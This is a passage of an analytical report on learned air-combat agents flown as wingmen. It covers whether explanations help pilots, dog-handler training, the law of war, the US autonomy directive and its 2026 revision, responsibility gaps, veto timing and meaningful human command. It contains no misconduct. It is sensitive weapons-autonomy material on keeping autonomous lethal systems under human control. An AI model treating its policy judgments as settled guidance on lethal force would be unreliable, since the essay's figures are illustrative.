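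Wood's 2024 paper also discusses such a mistake, in which the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship with an advanced combat system, took an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machine, and between units, and argues that better communication would have prevented the attack. All of the system could be explained in principle, but it was probably too complicated for the crew to follow in practice, and being explainable in principle does not help a crew that has no time to question the system.

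Pilots also rely on missiles and human wingmen without inspecting how either works. A learned agent is more like the wingman, because it chooses among many tactics, while a missile has one narrow job. Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*, arguing that human minds are opaque too and that trust in AI-based research does not require full transparency. He was answering Koskinen, who holds that nobody can take proper responsibility for the workings of an opaque system.

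But a human wingman can answer questions over the radio, and one who says "I'll take the left one" usually does. Peters himself argued in 2022 that people are less opaque than AI, because the reasons they give also shape what they do. People may also be easier to predict. In an experiment reported by Kandul (2023), participants predicted another person's performance better than an AI's. Years of flying with human wingmen may therefore prepare a pilot poorly for judging one trained by reinforcement learning.

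The remaining objection is that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky". Anyone who saw only those marks would have found them convincing, but the marks for "transverse flute" on the same photograph were almost identical.

*Don't be Fooled* (2024) tested the harm in an experiment with 160 people. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, participants picked up the flawed reasoning, performed worse with the AI, and afterwards had a poorer grasp of how to do the task themselves. A pilot could suffer the same harm from an agent that turns away at the right moment but labels the maneuver wrongly, because nothing goes wrong in flight that would expose the mistake.

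### Humans as handlers

If explanations are unreliable and records incomplete, familiarity with the system might partly make up for it. In his 2024 paper, Wood argued that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with military dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood's example is his Labrador, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing, some of which mean Wood should leash him. An animal psychologist would know more about dogs in general but be worse at predicting Buddy's behavior.

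Wood develops the proposal in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Handlers would join while the system is still in training, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions are safe enough to release it, and they would bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. The British military ethics teaching card *Principles into Practice* applies the same dog-handler analogy to keeping responsibility when direct control is impossible.

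Wood thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, but could also create a false sense of security, and that only research on real teams can show which effect is larger. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that good use of opaque systems depends on trained judgment that nobody can write down as rules. They also describe judgment as a finite resource, which could be a problem for a pilot managing four drones.

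Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* yet. The closest objection came earlier, in Crootof's *Limits of Analogy* (2018), which argued that law written for other entities does not fit autonomous weapons and that these weapons need new law. Her argument concerns regulation, so handler training could still be a good idea even if she is right.

Wood raises several objections himself. A fault in networked software can affect many aircraft at once, whereas a dog's mistake is limited to that dog. Software errs because of bad data or enemy jamming rather than fear or excitement, so its warning signs differ from a dog's. A handler can also grow too attached, as did one soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Even a good handler cannot be sure what a system will do in a new environment.

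Air combat adds difficulties that Wood's sketch does not resolve. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but the Air Force wants to update CCA software overnight. The pilot also sees several drones as symbols on a tablet, while a dog handler watches one animal from nearby. A drone may also give no sign that it is making a mistake. The small interceptor drone that chased a false target, for example, kept flying normally towards it. Familiarity seems most promising for one or two aircraft whose software changes rarely, but nobody has yet tested the handler approach with air combat agents.

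### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation is useful if it leads people to accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice. The most relevant experiment comes from civil aviation. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots a tablet that helped them choose an airport in an emergency. In one simulated flight, Hamburg airport closed and the software favoured Hanover, without accounting for the other diverted aircraft that would fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the data in its table.

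| What the tablet displayed | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations, with problems at each airport highlighted | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights during normal flight and the emergency, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout, plus recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, and its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. No group received recommendations without highlights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Still, the highlights seemed to matter. A red mark for slightly wet runways discouraged some pilots from choosing Berlin, even though they considered the runways safe. The software's recommendations were hard to trace because its hand-tuned formula had so many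 criteria, but the software was not a learned agent.

Newer experiments on other tasks have mostly also found that explanations make people more likely to agree with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that difference could be chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mainly when the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasons made people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice. In most of its conditions, people with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time.

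More agreement can help the team if the agent is reliable enough. Suppose an explanation makes pilots 5 percentage points more likely to let an agent attack, whether or not the attack will succeed. As in the earlier example, a success gains 10 points and a failure loses 30. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the explanation gains the team an average of 0.05 × (8 − 6) = 0.1 points per attack. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the explanation loses the team 0.05 × (12 − 6) = 0.3 points. The explanation helps only when the success rate is above 75%, and above that rate the pilot should let every attack go ahead anyway. An order to trust the agent more would have the same effect.

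#### When explanations help

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that experts inspecting images did better when the AI marked the areas behind its judgment. An inspector can check the marked areas directly. A pilot can similarly check a display that points to a missile track the pilot's own sensors also show, but not one that gives only a label.

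Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone. In the typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right.

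| Conditions with explanations | Joint performance relative to the better one alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback on results | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback on results | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The scores are in standard deviations, so without feedback the pairs did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better partner alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out what happened next. In combat they often don't find out, but a simulator can replay a fight with the AI's advice followed and with it rejected.

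Explaining an agent's weaknesses may be more useful than explaining its choices. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that explaining weaknesses helped in a task that changed while people worked on it. Such a task is closer to flying than judging written advice is. Pilots could learn an agent's weaknesses before takeoff.

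These experiments support a warning more strongly than they support any cockpit design. The tendency to agree more appears across several tasks, and possibly among airline pilots, so fighter pilots probably have it too. The effect could be much larger or smaller in combat. *AI Knows Best?* left the effect of time pressure to later research, and none of these experiments used a learned air combat agent.

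### Who needs an explanation, and when?

Kong and colleagues class pilots separately, as expert users who want detailed information about their field. Developers need detail about the model, and regulators need evidence that it meets standards. But the same pilot can use much more detail in a briefing room than in a fight.

| Person and moment | Main need | Evidence that explanations or records can meet it |
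|---|---|---|
| Engineer, debugging | The cause of a fault | Good, in simulation |
| Tester, certifying | The conditions in which the agent fails | Partial |
| Pilot, before the mission | The agent's weaknesses and likely behaviour | Promising |
| Pilot, during the mission | What it will do next, and when to step in | Weak |
| Pilot, after the mission | What happened and what to expect next time | Promising |
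| Commander | Reliability in these conditions, and firm limits | Partial |
| Investigator | What the agent received and did | Untested for explanations |

The case for explanations is strongest for engineers, because they have time to check them. Saldiran and colleagues' reward map, for example, showed which estimates conflicted when their agent fought worse on one side. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the military after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and why, for people assessing an AI, and found that it helped them find faults. This result supports explanations used within a careful procedure more than explanations on their own.

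A tester can use explanation methods to decide what to test. If attribution scores show that an agent depends heavily on one sensor, the tester can schedule more flights with that sensor degraded. The results of those flights, rather than the scores, would be the evidence for certification.

Before a mission, the pilot needs to know where the agent is weak and which plays it will fly. *Beyond Recommendations* gives some support for preparing early. When a passenger had a simulated heart attack, pilots who received recommendations only in the emergency decided no faster than those with plain data. Pilots who also had the software's support during normal flight decided 82 seconds faster than the recommendation-only group, although that difference could be due to chance. Many of them had already picked an airport and only needed to confirm it quickly. For comparison, the pilot in the earlier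 air combat example had 67 seconds for the whole decision to attack.

Reading an explanation during a fight takes attention away from the pilot's other tasks. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* reports three experiments in which explanations helped people retrace a system's reasoning but also made the task more complex. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose software that would detect stress and workload from signals such as heart activity and eye movements, and shorten its explanations when the user is overloaded. They have not tested it, and in a fighter it could mistake the effects of a hard turn for stress, since both raise the heart rate. A short statement of the agent's next move, or a warning that the situation is unfamiliar, may be the most a pilot can use.

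After landing, the pilot has time for a full explanation and can compare it with the result. Berger and colleagues' finding about feedback is most relevant here. A debrief could also test whether pilots can predict the agent's next move, which would be better than asking them whether they understand it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who did better on an objective test of which information mattered also made better decisions with the AI, while greater trust did not improve their results.

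A commander deciding whether to send the aircraft mainly needs a reliability record broken down by conditions. Commanders can also restrict the agent before launch. In a 2025 paper, Wood and a colleague discuss setting limits and targeting parameters this way as a form of control that does not require someone to watch the whole mission.

Advice on strategy is harder, because each plan may be new and have no record. War on the Rocks compares a commander given a baffling plan by an AI to General Sherman, who doubted Grant's plan to take Vicksburg in the American Civil War but followed orders. The plan worked, but it is a weak argument for trusting baffling plans, because people remember the ones that succeeded. A commander with hours to decide, unlike a pilot in a dogfight, can ask for the assumptions behind a plan and have staff check them.

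An investigator needs a recording more than an explanation. The aircraft should record the agent's inputs and commands, the pilot's orders, what the display showed, and which software version and processor were in use. The processor matters because PHANG-MAN's developers found that the same network could win a fight on one computer and lose it on another. Investigators can then test several explanation methods against the original agent. Otherwise, they may be able to explain only what a later version would have done.

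## What do law and military policy require of a decision made by a learned agent?

Investigators judge an attack by the law of war, which places duties on people and states, not on weapons. A learned agent cannot obey or break that law, so investigators have to examine the actions of the people who built, approved and launched it.

### The rules on attack

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state. The rule of *distinction* allows attackers to aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighters, and never at civilians or civilian aircraft. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. *Precautions* require the people planning an attack to do everything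 feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Lawyers apply these rules to the information people had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time. A pilot who hits an airliner despite taking every feasible precaution may not have broken the rules, but firing at an unidentified radar return breaks them even if the target turns out to be a bomber.

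Software can help with distinction, because identifying an aircraft relies largely on measurement, but proportionality is harder. If an enemy fighter is shot down over a town, its wreckage could kill people on the ground. Designers could penalize civilian deaths in the agent's reward, but they would have to decide months in advance how many deaths outweigh destroying one fighter. The answer depends on whether that fighter is about to bomb a city or is flying home. A commander can avoid leaving this judgment to the agent by forbidding shots over the town.

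### A fighter or an airliner?

Suppose a pilot sends an uncrewed wingman to patrol an area, and jamming then cuts the radio link. The wingman's radar picks up a contact that does not answer identification signals. The onboard software labels it a fighter, and the pilot can neither confirm this nor object.

In tests, the software correctly labelled 98% of fighters, but it also labelled 1% of airliners as fighters. Suppose jamming raises that 1% to 10%. The chance that a "fighter" is really an airliner also depends on the traffic:

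| Airliners wrongly labelled as fighters | Civil flights banned (1 contact in 200 is an airliner) | Normal traffic (19 contacts in 20 are airliners) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, in clear conditions | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 6 |
| 10%, under jamming | About 1 in 2,000 | About 2 in 3 |

In normal traffic, 1,000 contacts include 950 airliners and 50 fighters. In clear conditions, the software labels an average of 9.5 of the airliners and 49 of the fighters as fighters, so about one in six of the contacts it labels as fighters is an airliner. Wood and colleagues point out that people can rarely tell from a system itself whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

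Before launch, the commander therefore had to know which civil flights to expect, how often the software errs with and without jamming, and what the aircraft does when it loses its link. A commander could reasonably allow the wingman to fire if civil flights were banned and these error rates had been tested, but it is hard to see how that would be reasonable in normal traffic.

The commander also had to consider alternatives, such as whether the wingman could fly closer and use a camera, or hold its fire until the link returned. Waiting might be too risky for a crewed fighter, but an uncrewed one has no crew to lose, so it can wait more often, unless it is protecting someone else, such as the pilot who sent it.

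If the wingman shoots down an airliner and returns, engineers can replay its recorded inputs through the same software. They might find that it would have held fire if the contact had been flying 50 metres per second slower. That would help explain the error, but investigators would also need the civil flight schedule, the test results and the orders to judge the commander. If the wingman doesn't return, investigators may have no data from after jamming cut the link and removed the pilot's veto.

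### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish the result.

Reviewers can judge a bomb by its accuracy and blast, but for a learned agent that affects targeting, they also need to know how it behaves in the conditions where commanders will use it. Its test results therefore become legal evidence. In the airliner case, the reviewers would need the agent's error rate for airliners, reported separately for clear and jammed conditions.

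Retraining complicates legal review because the agent that flies may differ from the one lawyers reviewed. Article 36 does not specify how large a change makes a weapon new. US policy is clearer because it requires a legal review when a military service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The central standard of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that the people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

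How much review a weapon needs depends on who selects the targets. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. For an armed wingman, this gives the following results:

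| What the wingman can do | Category | Special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a contact the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any aircraft in a flight of four the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of a given type it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at the crewed fighter, while the pilot can stop it | Autonomous but supervised, for defence | No |

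A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, suggest them to the pilot, rank the ones the pilot has chosen and time the shot. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could do all of this without triggering the senior review. If people keep choosing every target for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, those aircraft may never need the review, no matter how much of their flying and tactics is learned.

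The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to be incapable of choosing new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that requirement, but its definitions lead to much the same result, because a wingman designed to choose new targets after losing its link would be an autonomous weapon and would need approval. Any weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must also break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

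#### The senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that testers have tried the weapon against realistic enemy actions, and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.

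The safety standard is acceptable risk, not the lowest possible risk. The Department of Defense points out in its definition of failure that a weapon could achieve the lowest risk by never engaging anything.

A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new senior review if it takes the weapon outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes still need testing to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. Who decides that a change is small is therefore important for software that the Air Force wants to update overnight. A retrained network may have the same structure and job but behave differently in a situation that nobody tested.

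The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a separate legal review is still required. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and more openness about the senior reviews. It also pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

#### Is explainability required?

The directive loosely requires explainability. A weapon's design must include "appropriate" technology and data that are inspectable, auditable and "explainable by relevant personnel". What is appropriate depends on how much harm an unintended attack or outside interference could do. The department's ethical principles, which the directive includes, also require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how it operates.

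These provisions cover the technology and its data, not individual decisions. The relevant personnel could be engineers, and the text does not require an agent to give a pilot its reason for a turn. For the pilot, the Department of Defense requires a display that a trained operator can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear ways to switch functions on and off. A display that reads "link lost, weapons off" would provide this feedback without explaining the agent's choices.

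The word "appropriate" lets officials decide that test results, records and documentation are enough, so explanations of single decisions are best seen as one way to meet the requirement. Someone could read the requirement more strictly and argue that nobody can explain the technology if engineers know how a network learned but cannot tell why it labels some airliners as fighters.

Practice may be looser than the written policy. The department also set out six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects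 are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The office responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, which is a more direct sign of weakness.

#### A revision due in September

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in memorandum NSPM-11. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

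According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear accountability. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the revised directive should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that rewriting the directive quickly could shorten testing or reduce human judgment.

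Experts disagree about how much the directive needs to change. An article in Just Security argues for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. The change would matter for a mixed team because the directive exempts unarmed aircraft. An unarmed scout could misidentify an airliner and pass the track to an armed wingman, and a review of the wingman alone might miss the source of the error.

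Several senators tried to put safeguards into law in June 2026. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set statutory requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A law would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive by itself.

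Suppliers may also have less control than before over how the military uses their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If a supplier cannot forbid a use by contract, the law and the directive are the main remaining limits.

### Australia, Britain and China

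Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to carry out weapon reviews. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. *Control* is narrower than command and covers authority over part of what subordinates do. On this view, a commander can hand a task to a drone and remain accountable for the task.

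Britain comes closer to requiring explanations. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and that designers build the systems to make this possible. The decision to label a contact a fighter is an output, so the principle covers it more clearly than the US text does. But the word "appropriately" leaves British officials about as free as American ones to decide how much understanding is enough.

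China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but it defined them so narrowly that Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and had to keep learning by itself in ways that exceeded human expectations. A wingman that a pilot can call back would fall outside that definition, as would an agent whose network is frozen after training, so China could support such a ban and still build every aircraft described here.

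### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an international agreement without deciding in advance what kind of agreement it would be. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules.

The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and either could block them because the UN expert group works by consensus. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer phrase allows for the difference between empty and crowded airspace, but does not settle whether a wingman out of contact may choose a target.

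### Is anybody to blame?

If the wingman shoots down the airliner, some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to hold responsible. This is the *responsibility gap*, and the argument for it runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a death only if they could foresee the act that caused it and had control over that act.
2. Nobody could foresee that the agent would attack this airliner.
3. Nobody controlled the agent when it fired.
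4. The agent is a machine and cannot bear blame itself.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

The second premise is true of this particular airliner, but a commander with the test results could foresee this kind of mistake. In normal traffic, about one in six aircraft labelled "fighter" would be an airliner. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child, even though the driver could not foresee which child would run out.

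Hepworth and colleagues attack the third premise. They argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decided to build the wingman, approve it and launch it. This is a good reply to the claim that no human decision was involved, but it doesn't show that any of those people did something wrong. The engineers might have reported the error rate honestly, the testers might have checked it, and the commander might have relied on a notice that civil flights in the area had stopped. If an airline then flew there by mistake, everyone on the military side may have acted reasonably. It would then be right to blame none of them, as it can be after an accident with a human pilot.

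The doctrine of *command responsibility* fits learned agents badly. It makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. A machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decision to launch. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it, so a careless launch might not support a war crimes charge, though a military can still punish it as neglect of duty.

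A law can also name a responsible person in advance. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain with command authority over the weapon. Investigators would then know where to start. But that officer could be a general who knew nothing about the flight, and it would be unfair to blame the general for a pilot's recklessness.

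States can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States, without accepting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The responsibility gap is therefore much smaller than claimed, and is mostly a gap in criminal law for careless decisions spread across many people.

### When a veto comes too late

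A working radio link does not guarantee control either, because the pilot may be too busy to respond. A wingman that needs approval then holds its fire, but if the pilot can only veto the shot, the wingman fires.

Suppose a pilot needs between 4 and 12 seconds to notice a planned attack, check the target and object, with every time in that range equally likely. The two sides close at 600 metres per second, as in the earlier engagement:

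| Time allowed for a veto | Objections that arrive in time | Distance closed while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 100% | 7.2 km |
| 10 s | 75% | 6.0 km |
| 6 s | 25% | 3.6 km |
| 3 s | None | 1.8 km |

An air force that wants to avoid losing those kilometres has a reason to shorten the wait. With a three-second wait, the pilot is still officially on the loop but cannot stop anything. The table also describes a favourable case, in which only one wingman needs attention and the pilot spots every wrong target.

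An earlier request would give the pilot more time to decide. If the wingman announces its target at 50 km and fires at 30 km, the pilot has 33 seconds. But identification is usually less certain at longer range, so the pilot might approve a target that the sensors would have identified as an airliner ten seconds later. The wingman would have to request approval again if the identification changed.

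### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues conclude that militaries should replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They define control as direct oversight by a person who understands what the system is doing and can intervene. Such control requires a dependable link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Under command, a person sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them.

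The idea is modeled on *mission command*, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how. The researchers credit an earlier version to Devitt (2023), who compared it to the instructions patients leave for their medical care in case they cannot speak for themselves. A commander might order a wingman to attack only the four aircraft already on its track list, to stay inside a marked area until 14:30, and to hold fire and come home if it loses contact for a minute.

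For the airliner case, that order is clearly better than a veto nobody can use. A run-time monitor could enforce the area, the time and the loss-of-contact rule. The order would also record what the commander intended, which would help an investigator. But the US directive already permits most of these limits, so the proposal changes the division of work less than its name suggests.

Mission command also depends on a subordinate who understands why the order matters. Hepworth and colleagues include a comparison in which mutual trust does not apply to machines, and shared understanding, intent and disciplined initiative apply only in part. A human wingman who sees an airliner's lights knows that the commander would not want it shot down, even if the order did not mention airliners. A learned agent has only its inputs, its training and any limits people have set. An agent ordered to attack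 any fighter in the area can follow the order exactly and still destroy an airliner that its software has mislabelled as a fighter.
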